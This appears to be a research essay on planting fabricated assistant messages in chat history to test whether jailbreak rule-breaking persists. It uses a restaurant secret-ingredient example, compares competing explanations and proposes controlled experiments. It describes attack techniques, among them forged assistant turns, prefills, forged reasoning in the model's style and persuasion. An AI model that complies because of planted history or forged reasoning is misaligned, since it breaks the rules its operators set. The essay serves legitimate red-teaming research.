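# Fabricated assistant turns in dialogue history as a test of jailbreak persistence

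## What a planted assistant message is and what the test asks

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. Before writing each reply, it processes the whole conversation so far, including earlier replies labeled as its own. Those replies are ordinary text, and many services let whoever submits the conversation edit or invent them. Researchers and attackers both insert a made-up reply, labeled as the model's, in which the model appears to have already broken one of its rules, and then see whether it keeps breaking that rule.

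A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to break a rule, either one its developer trained into it or one set by the business running it. The effect seems to carry over to other topics. According to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a system that has broken a rule on one topic often becomes more willing to discuss related ones. This is an impression, since the post's tests scored each forbidden task separately and did not measure the effect. *Persistence* is how much more often a model breaks a rule in later replies when the conversation already contains a violation than when it contains a neutral message in the same place. Inserted messages help in studying persistence because they put a violation in the record that the model did not produce, whereas in a jailbroken conversation the model normally produced the violation itself.

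### How a chat becomes one text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training a model for chat does not change this. The developer first trains it on a huge body of text and then trains it further on text laid out as messages, but, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens". (Hugging Face maintains a software library that many researchers use to run models.)

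The application stores a chat as a list in which each message has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", and content. A template then flattens the list into one string, with special tokens that mark where each message starts and who is speaking. The template ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant reply, and the model continues from there. If the programmer leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers are a convention and differ from model to model. Hugging Face gives an example of two chat models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

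OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its guide to the format of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. A user asks for 2 + 2, and the model generates some reasoning, the answer, and a token that makes the software stop generating. When the user follows up with 9 / 2, the software builds a new text from the old question, the old answer, the new question and the marker for a new reply. It drops the earlier reasoning and replaces the stop token with the marker that ends every other message. When the model starts on 9 / 2, nothing in the sequence shows whether the model generated the 4 or somebody typed it.

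The model also has no other memory to check the text against. Its parameters stay the same between replies, and OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and stateless, so the server carries nothing over unless the developer asks it to store the conversation. When an assistant appears to remember what it told you a minute ago, it is processing a transcript that includes its earlier reply.

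A model may not treat a message as the assistant's just because it carries the assistant's label. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can identify who is speaking, either from the special tokens that mark a message's role or from the message's style and meaning. A short instruction looks like a user's whatever markers surround it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports a test on a chat about growing tomatoes, using probes that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it associates with each token. The researchers ran the chat with correct markers, with no markers, and with everything wrapped in the user's markers. Where style and markers disagreed, the internal signal followed style. The evidence is limited because it comes from one chat, and probe readings don't directly measure behavior. Still, it gives reason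 to doubt that putting the assistant's label on a message written by hand is enough to make a model treat it as the assistant's.

### Who supplies the transcript

Developers use most commercial models through an API, an interface that takes a request from a program and returns a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request, and adds that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, the company's model. OpenAI's documentation includes a harmless example of a fabricated assistant message, in a knock-knock joke where the developer writes both the user's lines and the assistant's "Who's there?".

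Microsoft, which published an attack of this kind called the Context Compliance Attack, says most providers leave the history to the client because a service that stores nothing is easier to run at scale. Microsoft's own Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT keep the conversation on the server, where a user cannot rewrite it. Developers can now have the history stored for them too. OpenAI offers lasting conversation objects, and Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. The model has to process the same transcript wherever it is stored, so OpenAI bills developers for every earlier token in a stored chain as new input. Optional storage does not prevent fabrication as long as the same service also accepts a history from the caller.

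The label "assistant" marks a message's place in the conversation and does not guarantee that the model wrote it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, defines an assistant message as one sampled from the language model, but acknowledges that developers may send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. It ranks the sources of instructions and gives assistant messages no authority. It adds that the assistant should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level rules. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026; the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention message roles.) By that standard, an earlier violation does not justify another, whoever wrote it, and any degree of persistence is a failure.

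### One conversation with three histories

Suppose a restaurant puts an assistant on its website. The system message, the operator's standing instruction at the top of the conversation, describes the menu, identifies miso as the secret ingredient in the house sauce, and forbids the assistant to name it. A customer asks why the sauce tastes so rich, and the transcript contains a reply. The customer then asks for a shopping list to make the dish at home. The experimenter records whether the list includes miso.

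Only the reply in the middle varies.

| Version | What the assistant's first reply contains | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine violation | It credits the richness to miso | The model under test, in this conversation |
| Planted violation | It credits the richness to miso | The experimenter |
| Neutral turn | It explains that the sauce simmers for six hours | Either of them |

A *genuine turn* is an assistant message that the model under test generated itself in that conversation. To get a genuine violation, the experimenter may have to run the opening question many times and keep the runs in which one occurs. A *planted turn* is a message under the assistant's label that someone else wrote or altered. Its main appeal is that it is easy to produce.

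Suppose that in a hundred runs of each version, miso appears on the shopping list 60 times after a genuine violation, 45 times after a planted one, and 10 times after a neutral turn, whether the neutral turn was genuine or planted. Persistence is then 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points for genuine violations and 45 − 10 = 35 points for planted ones. The *authorship gap* is persistence after genuine turns minus persistence after planted turns, which here is 15 points. The neutral version lets the experimenter separate the carry-over from the rate at which this assistant reveals the recipe anyway.

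The system message has to name the ingredient in all three versions. Otherwise the model would learn the ingredient from the violations but not from the neutral turn, and the test would measure what the model knows. The example still has a flaw, because there is little reason to guard a secret that has just been revealed, and a model that repeats "miso" may be doing so only for that reason. A better test would have the rule cover two sauces, put the violation in a reply about one, and then ask about the other.

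If the experimenter copies a genuine violation word for word into an otherwise identical conversation, and the special tokens also match, the model receives the same input and assigns the same probabilities to what comes next. Any measured authorship gap is then due to chance. A model can respond to authorship only through traces of it in the input. Wording is one possible trace, since a person may misjudge how the assistant would phrase a message that gives away a recipe.

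Hidden reasoning can also distinguish a planted message from a real one. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and some services include it in the conversation history. Anthropic asks developers to return each response unchanged because it can contain such reasoning. OpenAI sends reasoning back in encrypted form and lets some models use it in later turns. A message that an experimenter typed has none. In an ordinary chat with gpt-oss, the software drops old reasoning once the model has answered, so a planted message that exactly copies a real one can't be identified by its missing reasoning.

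### Planted turns and prefills

A *prefill* is text that someone writes as the start of the model's next reply. In the restaurant example, the customer would ask for the shopping list, and the experimenter would begin the assistant's answer with "You will need noodles, spring onions and", leaving the model to continue the sentence. Anthropic counts an assistant message as a prefill only if it comes last in the request.

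A planted turn, unlike a prefill, is a finished message. The end-of-message marker closes it, the user speaks again, and the model begins a new reply, in which it can refuse from the first word. With a prefill, the software removes the closing marker, so the most likely next token is one that continues the unfinished sentence, and the model can refuse only by breaking off partway through its own answer. Anthropic calls prefilling the more powerful technique in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a model). A high rate of rule-breaking after a prefill is therefore weak evidence about persistence, which concerns what a model does when it starts a new reply.

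Hugging Face's standard text-generation tool treats a conversation ending in an assistant message as a prefill and continues that message, unless the programmer overrides this. Someone who plants a violation and forgets to add the next user message will therefore test a prefill by accident, and may report the result as a planted-turn result. On the older Claude models that still accept prefills, a prefill also switches off the model's reasoning without any error message. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject prefills, but the API still accepts assistant messages that the caller wrote earlier in the history, so outside researchers can test planted turns on those models but not prefills.

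Studies use the word "prefill" in different ways. Anthropic writes "full-turn prefill" for harmful past turns that a tester has injected in the model's voice, and "partial-turn prefill" for an incomplete turn at the end. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses "prefill" for both, and its harmless test questions include examples of each. Claude Opus 4.5, asked to choose between indie games and blockbusters, consistently picks indie games. In one condition, the researchers wrote roughly the first 25 words of an answer in favour of blockbusters, stopped mid-sentence and had the model continue. In another, they wrote a complete answer in favour of blockbusters and followed it with a user message asking for one final choice. Of these two conditions, only the second contains a planted past turn in the sense used here, so readers need to check each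 study's set-up before comparing results.

### The question

The label "assistant" also names a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. It describes the Assistant as the character whose replies the model produces in a chat, with traits refined in the later stages of training. This default character, the *Assistant persona*, is helpful and honest, and in the restaurant example it is also supposed to keep quiet about the miso. A planted violation is an assistant message that is out of character for this persona and that the model did not write.

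The test measures whether a planted assistant message sustains rule-breaking as well as one the model wrote. If it does, the violation only has to be in the transcript, and later replies don't depend on the model having produced it. An attacker who can write the history would then get the whole carry-over effect without first jailbreaking the model. Researchers could also use planted turns in place of genuine ones, which are harder to produce, at least for models and rules where someone has checked that the two have the same effect.

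If planted violations persist less than the model's own, something in the input distinguishes the two, and experiments that rely on planted violations will understate how long a real jailbreak lasts. Planted violations could also persist more. An experimenter may write a violation more flagrant than any the model would produce, and the model may then follow it further or return to refusing.

Neither answer by itself explains why violations persist. Equal persistence would be expected if the model simply continues the pattern of the preceding text, but also if it avoids contradicting what the assistant has already said, or infers from the transcript that this assistant is indiscreet. A planted turn contains the same words as a genuine one, so each of these mechanisms would respond to both in the same way.

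## What each explanation of persistence predicts

Researchers have offered four explanations of why a model that has broken a rule keeps breaking it. On the copying account, the model continues the pattern of the earlier text. On the consistency account, it avoids contradicting what the assistant has already said or agreed to. On the character account, it infers what kind of speaker the assistant is and writes as that speaker. On the misplaced-trust account, it keeps breaking the rule because safety training taught it to scrutinize the user's messages but not the ones labeled as its own.

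Under all four accounts, a planted turn that exactly copies a genuine one must have the same effect, because the model receives the same input in both cases.

### Where an authorship gap can come from

Let V(t) be the chance that the model breaks the rule later on, given that an earlier assistant message has the text t. V depends on t and on the rest of the transcript, but not on who wrote t. (Servers often save intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but the same tokens give the same results, so the saved results hold no extra trace of authorship.)

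An experiment compares a set of genuine violations with a set of planted ones, and the two sets usually contain different texts. If G(t) is the share of genuine violations with the text t, and P(t) is the share of planted violations with that text, then

authorship gap = Σ [G(t) − P(t)] × V(t)

where the sum runs over every text in either set. The rate after neutral turns cancels out.

In the restaurant example, miso reappeared on 60% of the shopping lists after genuine violations and on 45% after planted ones. Suppose that violations come in two styles, a passing mention of miso and a dramatic confession that the assistant is giving away a secret, and that miso reappears 65% of the time after a passing mention and 40% of the time after a confession. If passing mentions make up 80% of the model's own violations but only 20% of the experimenter's, the overall rates are 60% and 45%. In this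 case, the model responds to each style in the same way whoever wrote the message, and the 15-point gap arises only because a larger share of the experimenter's violations are confessions.

The two sets can also differ in how well the message fits its context. A genuine violation follows something that provoked it, usually a jailbreak prompt, but an experimenter can insert a fabricated one after any question. The sets can also differ in whether the message comes with hidden reasoning, and the absence of reasoning may have its own effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how well models carry out long tasks, describes Gemma 3 models from Google that stopped writing out their reasoning when the earlier turns contained none, even when explicitly told to reason. If reasoning helps a model notice that a request is forbidden, a planted turn without reasoning could increase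 rule-breaking simply because the model then answers without reasoning first.

The four accounts differ over which features of the text raise V, so they can be tested by changing one feature at a time.

### The copying account

The copying account explains persistence entirely as the continuation of a pattern. Documents tend to go on as they began, so a model trained to predict them learns to continue patterns in its input. If the transcript shows the assistant complying with a forbidden request, it becomes more likely to comply with another. This effect doesn't require the model to represent who wrote the earlier answer.

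*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) comes closest to this position. The researchers placed wrong answers in conversations, either as a user's suggestion or as an earlier assistant reply, and tested ten models on ten tasks. Performance fell by 38% on math and 40% on coding for a group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wrong answers did not have to be plausible. On multiple-choice questions the researchers drew a wrong option at random, and on geometry problems that a model always solved they used a random whole number between 0 and 100. Models repeated even errors they would not have made themselves, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the model recognizes its own earlier work and stands by it.

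The errors hurt performance whether they were labeled as the user's or the assistant's. This does not clearly favor copying, because a model could repeat the user's errors out of deference and the assistant's out of consistency, and the scores would be much the same. Correct answers provide better evidence for copying. When a conversation contained an unusual but working solution to a programming problem, models tended to reuse it instead of finding another. The character account does little to explain this result, because nothing in a correct solution suggests a careless or disobedient assistant.

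Nam and colleagues also found that performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. But none of this involved a rule that the models had learned to keep in safety training, so a model could repeat a wrong sum without having to overcome a habit of refusing.

Researchers have also studied related effects in agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. According to *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), success falls once the context contains the model's own earlier mistakes, even for larger models. The same paper notes that researchers established this effect with injected histories, so the mistakes were only labeled as the model's own. This literature therefore already assumes that planted and genuine turns are interchangeable.

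### The consistency account

People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, an effect psychologists call commitment. In the consistency account, which applies this idea to chat models, the assistant avoids saying anything that clashes with what it has already said. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that commitment was among the persuasion techniques that made GPT-4o mini much more likely to grant requests it would normally refuse. A larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested persuasion on three newer models that reason before they answer. Persuasion again raised compliance across 126,000 conversations, but Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes the effects as markedly weaker than in the first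 study.

A conversation in which the assistant has already granted a small request contains a pattern to copy and some evidence that this assistant tends to comply. Either could explain the commitment result, so the result doesn't prove a drive for consistency.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model given the chance to change its answer to a question kept the original more often when that answer was visible. This effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed its mind 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown, not a significant difference. Simple copying doesn't easily explain this, because the model could see an answer to copy in both versions and only the stated source changed. If the stated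 source is what matters, a fabricated turn labeled as the assistant's should influence its later responses as strongly as a genuine one, unless something in the text reveals the fabrication.

The consistency account also has a gap in explaining why assistants keep breaking rules. In the restaurant example, the system message forbids the assistant to name the secret ingredient, and the first violation already contradicts that instruction. The next reply could be consistent with either the instruction or the previous reply. The account needs a reason why the previous reply should take precedence, such as its being more recent or more specific, and its supporters have not yet settled on one.

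### The character account

On the character account, the model treats the transcript as evidence about who is speaking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, describes the inference:

P(speaker | reply) = P(speaker) × P(reply | speaker) ÷ P(reply)

P(speaker) is the prior, the probability of that kind of speaker before the reply appears. P(reply | speaker) is the probability that such a speaker would give that reply at that point in the conversation. P(reply) is the sum of P(speaker) × P(reply | speaker) over all the kinds of speaker considered, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to 1.

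The most developed version for chat models is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. They treat the later stages of training as evidence about the Assistant. Each example of a good reply raises the probability of the characters who would have given it and lowers that of the rest. Training still leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, which they say the conversation narrows further. They explain many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a prompt full of examples of the assistant complying, as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". They credit the general idea to several earlier writers and are unsure how much of a model's behavior it explains.

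How much a violation reveals depends on what came before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speaker is either the default Assistant (prior 0.99) or a rule-breaker (prior 0.01) who grants forbidden requests 95% of the time. A user sends a strong jailbreak prompt, one that gets even the default Assistant to comply 30% of the time, and the assistant complies. The probability that it is a rule-breaker is now

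(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 3%

The violation tells the model very little, because the prompt explains it. If the user had asked plainly, and the default Assistant grants such plain requests 0.1% of the time, the same reply would be far more telling:

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

Now suppose the next request is plain and the jailbreak prompt affected only the request it came with. The predicted chance of another violation is about 3% if the earlier violation followed a jailbreak prompt and 86% if it followed a plain request. Genuine violations mostly follow jailbreak prompts, since a model that grants one plain request in a thousand rarely breaks the rule without one. An experimenter can easily create the other case by planting a violation after an ordinary question. On these numbers, the planted violation would persist far more than the genuine one,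 entirely because of the request before it.

A third possibility is that someone else inserted the text, which is true when the turn is planted. Suppose the priors are 0.97 for the default Assistant, 0.01 for the rule-breaker and 0.02 for insertion, and that an inserter would produce text like this half the time.

| What the model sees | Default Assistant | Rule-breaker | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|
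| Compliance after a strong jailbreak prompt | 97% | 3% | Left out |
| Compliance after a plain request | 9% | 91% | Left out |
| Compliance after a plain request, with insertion possible | 5% | 46% | 49% |

Allowing for the possibility that the message was inserted lowers the probability of the rule-breaking character from 91% to 46%. If the planted message is also worded in a style that the assistant would use only a tenth as often, whichever character it is, the probability drops to about 9%. The character account therefore doesn't always predict that genuine violations persist better than planted ones. A planted violation is stronger evidence of a rule-breaking character because nothing provoked it, but weaker evidence if it doesn't sound like the assistant, and either effect can be larger. Models have some ability to judge whether a message was inserted. *The Assistant as a Privileged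 Persona* (G., 2026) reports that trained models can recognize their own output from a sentence or two.

The same reasoning applies when the conversation contains a visible excuse for the assistant's behavior. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. This broader effect went away when the training prompts asked for insecure code outright, so that writing it was no sign of malice. That evidence comes from training, which changes the model itself, and a single conversation may not work the same way.

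### Whether the assistant can recover

In the much-discussed 2023 post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo argues that if one violation can make the model treat the assistant as a rule-breaker, good behavior mostly can't undo it. The effect, named after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games, is that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. This happens because text that states a rule often goes on to show somebody breaking it, and because once a character has been described in detail, describing the opposite takes very little extra information.

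Nardo added a stronger claim, which *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* calls the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture: a long enough conversation will end with the model playing a character who only pretends to keep the rule. Such a character keeps the rule most of the time, so good behavior doesn't rule it out. A single violation, however, permanently rules out a sincere rule-keeper, who would never break the rule.

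Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* found a mistake in the conclusion. Suppose the sincere character always outputs A, the pretender outputs A or B with equal chance, and the two start at even odds. Each A doubles the odds in favor of the sincere character, so the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at 50%. Nardo agreed that the original argument was "sloppy". Other commenters tried to defend it by pointing out that a model with limited memory eventually loses the older evidence of good behavior. The objection doesn't affect the claim about reversal, which is the one that matters for persistence, because it concerns whether a switch has to happen.

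How hard reversal is depends on how often the rule-breaker behaves well. In the invented example, with insertion left out, a violation after a plain request put the rule-breaker at 91%. That rule-breaker refuses only 5% of the time, so one refusal of a plain request lowers its probability to 32%, and a second lowers it to about 2%. If the rule-breaker complies only half the time, one violation puts it at 83%, and it then takes three refusals to bring the probability below 50% and eight to bring it to 2%. Refusals will be scarce while the model is writing as a rule-breaker, so researchers who want to measure recovery may have to insert refusals too.

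Some evidence suggests that a model's estimates can go back and forth as it processes a text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the emotions in a story after every sentence. Its rating for happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. This is only weak evidence that a model's estimate of the assistant's character can do the same, because a story's mood is different from the assistant's character and nobody in the story had a reason to pretend.

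### Evidence from long runs of examples

The best quantitative support for a Bayesian account comes from prompts with many examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave the model Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 chat exchanges. In each one the user asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say, and the assistant answered as, for instance, a narcissist would. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to give the narcissist's answer to a new question. Their formula for the odds of the persona is

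log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose force. When α is 0, every example counts equally. The formula produces an S-shaped curve in which the persona barely shows at first, then takes over quickly, then levels off.

In the jailbreak case from the worked example, prior odds of 1 to 99 give b ≈ −4.6, and one violation after a strong jailbreak prompt adds 1.15, the logarithm of 0.95 ÷ 0.30. Making the rule-breaker as likely as the default Assistant takes four such violations if α = 0 and sixteen if α = 0.5. A test that plants a single violation is therefore at the flat start of the curve, where a real effect could be too small to detect.

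The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it toward a persona. In the formula, this acts like a change in the prior. They fitted four constants for each persona, then predicted the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. These predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. The researchers also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to overtake the default, with a correlation of 0.97.

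This impressive fit is weaker evidence for the character account than it seems, because a model that continues abstract patterns could produce the same curve. Half the questions called for "yes" and half for "no", so the model must have learned something more abstract than repeating one word, but it need not have been a character. Bigelow and colleagues found similar results on a task without personas, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. The researchers also supplied every example answer, so the study shows that the effects of planted turns accumulate but leaves open whether those of genuine turns accumulate faster.

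### The misplaced-trust account

Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, propose the asymmetric safety alignment hypothesis. In the conversations that developers use for safety training, the harmful material comes from users, and the assistant's messages are good replies for the model to imitate. The model is therefore trained extensively to refuse users but not at all to question the assistant's messages, so it treats text under the assistant's label as already vetted. They compare this to source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from.

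Their evidence is thin. They tested one of Google's Gemini image models and say that forged assistant messages worked significantly more often than established attacks through the user's message, but they show only sample images and report no success rates. In their design, the forged message also carries the harmful material itself, and the user only has to tell the model to proceed. This tests whether a harmful request gets through more easily when it is labeled as the assistant's message. It doesn't test persistence, which would require checking whether one violation leads to new ones.

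*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* has better evidence that models trust text that seems to be their own, although it concerns private reasoning, not finished replies. The researchers put forged reasoning in the user's message, written in the model's usual style. Harmful requests then succeeded about 60% of the time across six models that otherwise refused almost all of them. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as sensible ones (60% against 63%), so success apparently didn't depend on the quality of the argument. Keeping the argument but removing the style cut success from 61% to 10%.

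This supports the idea of misplaced trust but suggests that the trust follows style. Duan and Qian say that it follows the label, but the forged reasoning succeeded with the right style and the wrong label. If finished replies work the same way, a planted turn in an unfamiliar voice would lose most of its effect despite having the right label, producing an authorship gap. If trust follows the label alone, there should be no gap, because genuine and planted turns carry the same label.

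### Predictions side by side

For each explanation, the table gives the predicted effect on persistence of changing one feature of the test while keeping the rest the same. Some predictions are inferences from an explanation's logic, because its supporters have not addressed every case.

| Change to the test | Copying | Consistency | Character | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role label: attribute the violation to someone other than the assistant | Little change | Falls | Falls | Falls |
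| Wording: write the violation in a voice unlike the model's | Little change, though later replies may pick up the voice | Little change, if the message still commits the assistant | Falls if the text looks inserted, rises if it looks more defiant | No change if trust follows the label, falls if it follows style |
| Visible excuse: give the assistant a good reason for the first violation | Little change | Falls, if the reason covers only that one occasion | Falls | Little change |
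| Unrelated rules: test a rule that the violation did not touch | Little or no persistence | None, unless the assistant agreed to something general | Persistence, on rules the same character would break | Little or none |
| Distance: add turns in which no rule is at stake | Fades | Holds until the assistant takes it back | Holds, since these turns say little about character | Holds while the message stays in the transcript |

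Changing the role label can only separate copying from the other three accounts. Moving a reply into the user's message also changes what it means, since a customer who mentions miso has broken no rule. Telling the model that a different chatbot wrote the reply, as in the change-of-mind experiment, is a cleaner test. A null result is also hard to interpret unless the model distinguishes the labels. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked for an internal signal that sets the model's own messages apart from everyone else's and found none in twelve of 25 chat models.

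The consistency and character accounts both predict that a visible excuse will weaken persistence. Suppose the restaurant customer has a severe soy allergy, and the assistant names miso because it contains soy. This reply doesn't commit the assistant to anything in the next conversation about sauces, and it suggests a considerate assistant more than an indiscreet one. To separate the two accounts, the experimenter has to test unrelated rules, because only the character account predicts much carry-over to them.

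If the second rule protects another recipe, copying also predicts some carry-over, because a model could continue the pattern "customer asks for a secret, assistant tells it". A rule against discussing politics would make a better test. Researchers testing the character account have to specify the character in advance, because if they choose it after seeing the results, they can make the account fit almost any outcome. An assistant that gives away a recipe might be a rebel, who would also insult the manager, or it might be too eager to please, in which case it would stay polite and hand out discounts.

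Distance only works as a test if the replies in between don't repeat the violation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a harmless case in which later replies did repeat an error. A model kept a running count over a long task, and at one step the researchers changed the number in its own earlier line to the true value plus 10. When nobody corrected the count, it stayed wrong. Each new line passed the error on to the next, so the model always had a recent copy, however far back the original was. When a reminder of the true value came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. Similarly, if a shopping list repeats the miso from the planted reply, a test five turns later measures the effect of both the list and the planted reply.

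## How to set up a fair comparison between planted and genuine turns

A fair comparison changes who wrote one assistant message and keeps the rest of the conversation as similar as possible. To extend the restaurant example, suppose the system message names miso as the secret ingredient in the house sauce and tamarind as the one in the dipping sauce, and forbids the assistant to reveal either. The customer first asks about the house sauce, and the assistant's reply either breaks the rule or doesn't. The customer later asks about the dipping sauce, and the experimenter counts the replies that name tamarind, which no earlier reply has revealed.

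Testing one restaurant would only show how the model handles one pair of sauces, so the experimenter invents several hundred restaurants. Each restaurant is one *item*, with its own two secrets and scripted customer, and the experimenter runs every item in every condition.

### Getting genuine violations

The cleanest way to get genuine violations is to ask an ordinary question many times. The experimenter sends the question about the house sauce, samples a hundred or more replies, and keeps the few that name miso. These replies differ from the rest only by chance, so the history contains no trick that could keep working in later turns, and a planted reply can follow exactly the same question. But this method can take many samples. If a model names miso once in a hundred replies, the experimenter needs about 40,000 replies to get one violation for each of 400 items, and a model trained thoroughly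 on the rule may never produce one.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often repeated sampling produces full compliance. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is picked. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial help and full compliance. In 454 request-model pairs, about one in eight, the model complied fully at least once.

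Those requests were far from a random sample. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fell in the same category. By that measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, and none of the requests about self-harm were. Repeated sampling therefore finds violations mainly where the rule is already weak. Suppose half the restaurants leak in 5% of replies and the other half in 0.1%. A hundred tries for each restaurant will produce a violation for 99% of the first half and about 10% of the second, so nine in ten of the usable items will come from the first half.

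If the experimenter compared genuine violations with ones planted across all the restaurants, the genuine ones would seem to persist better simply because they come from restaurants where the model breaks the rules more readily. The experimenter can avoid this by planting violations only in the items that also produced genuine ones. The result then holds for those items but may not hold for rules that the model almost never breaks unaided.

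A jailbreak prompt produces violations faster, but it stays in the history, so if the model names tamarind three turns later, either the prompt or the earlier violation could be the cause. The experimenter can control for this by keeping the prompt in every condition, including one where a harmless reply follows it. Subtracting the rate of naming tamarind in that condition from the rates in the others then removes the prompt's own effect. This fails when the prompt is too strong. If the model names tamarind 95% of the time even after a harmless reply, an earlier violation can raise that rate by at most five percentage points.

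Replacing the prompt with a plain question afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. The violation then answers a question the model never received, so it is a planted turn in the model's own words. A reply that the model wrote while the rule was missing from the system message is also a planted turn. Both kinds of reply are useful, but they belong with the planted versions.

### Writing the planted versions

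A useful first check is to save a genuine violation as text and paste an exact copy back under the assistant's label in the same conversation. Later violations should be as frequent as when the original conversation continues. A difference beyond chance means the software has changed the input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a related check in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, their study of edited conversations. They regenerated replies from unedited histories as well as edited ones, to separate the effect of an edit from the ordinary variation between runs.

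Saving a reply as text can change how it is divided into tokens. A model might write "tamarind" as "tam" and "arind", while the software that reads the saved text splits it into "tamar" and "ind". According to *Agentic RL*, a guide to training models on tasks with many steps, converting a reply to text and back usually but not always restores the same tokens. With open models, the experimenter can avoid the conversion. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option in the vLLM serving software that returns the exact token numbers along with the text.

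A bigger difference is that planted turns lack hidden reasoning. The experimenter can switch reasoning off, but the result may then not apply to the model as people use it. Removing old reasoning from every condition makes the turns comparable, but the model then sees genuine replies without the reasoning that preceded them. If a service normally keeps the reasoning, it is best to run the genuine turns both with and without it. Comparing the two runs shows how much of any gap in results between genuine and planted turns comes from the reasoning and how much from the visible words.

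After that, three kinds of planted text are worth comparing. The first is a paraphrase of the genuine violation, which is the closest test of whether style matters because it keeps the content and changes the wording. The test fails if the paraphrase also changes how blatant the violation is, so both versions should mention miso once, at about the same point and with about the same emphasis. If the model under test writes the paraphrase, the text will still be in that model's own style.

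A planted turn can be another model's violation, sampled from the same question, which is fluent and occurs naturally. But chat models often write alike, so a small gap between planted and genuine turns could mean either that authorship makes no difference or that the two styles were too similar to tell apart. A violation written by a person is closest to what an attacker would type, though it is also the least controlled, because people leave typos, skip the bullet points that chat models favor, and tend to overdo the confession. It is better to use several writers so that the experiment doesn't test one person's habits.

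Researchers estimating the danger from real attackers should keep the formatting differences between planted and genuine turns, because turns planted by attackers will have them too. If the goal is instead to test whether the model responds to its own way of phrasing things, they should first match the turns in length, layout and punctuation.

### The control conditions

The baseline is a neutral turn, which should be about as long as the violation. Repeated sampling already produces many neutral turns, since nearly all of the model's replies to the first question keep the secret, and the experimenter picks the one closest in length to the violation. Paraphrasing that turn as well gives a planted neutral turn, which shows whether wording the model didn't write is enough to disrupt its later behavior. Even so, a planted neutral turn still matches what the model would have done anyway, unlike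 a planted violation.

Length may matter less than one would expect. Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original's length. On 264 conversations about tasks such as coding and math, the short replacement raised scores by 6.9 points and the long one by 6.8. A real harmless reply is still the better control, because the study matched length in words rather than tokens, and a page of one repeated word would be odd for an assistant to write.

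A refusal is a poor baseline but a useful extra condition. Suppose the assistant answers the first question by saying that it can't discuss the recipe. If either the copying or the character account is right, this should make a later refusal more likely. Comparing violations with refusals would then overstate persistence, because the difference would include the refusal's effect as well as the violation's. Comparing refusals with neutral turns shows how large the refusal's effect is.

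In the last control, the customer's message quotes the violation as something the customer read elsewhere. If tamarind then appears as often as it does after a planted violation, exposure to the leaked secret is enough to produce that rate. A lower rate is harder to interpret, because in this version the assistant hasn't broken a rule.

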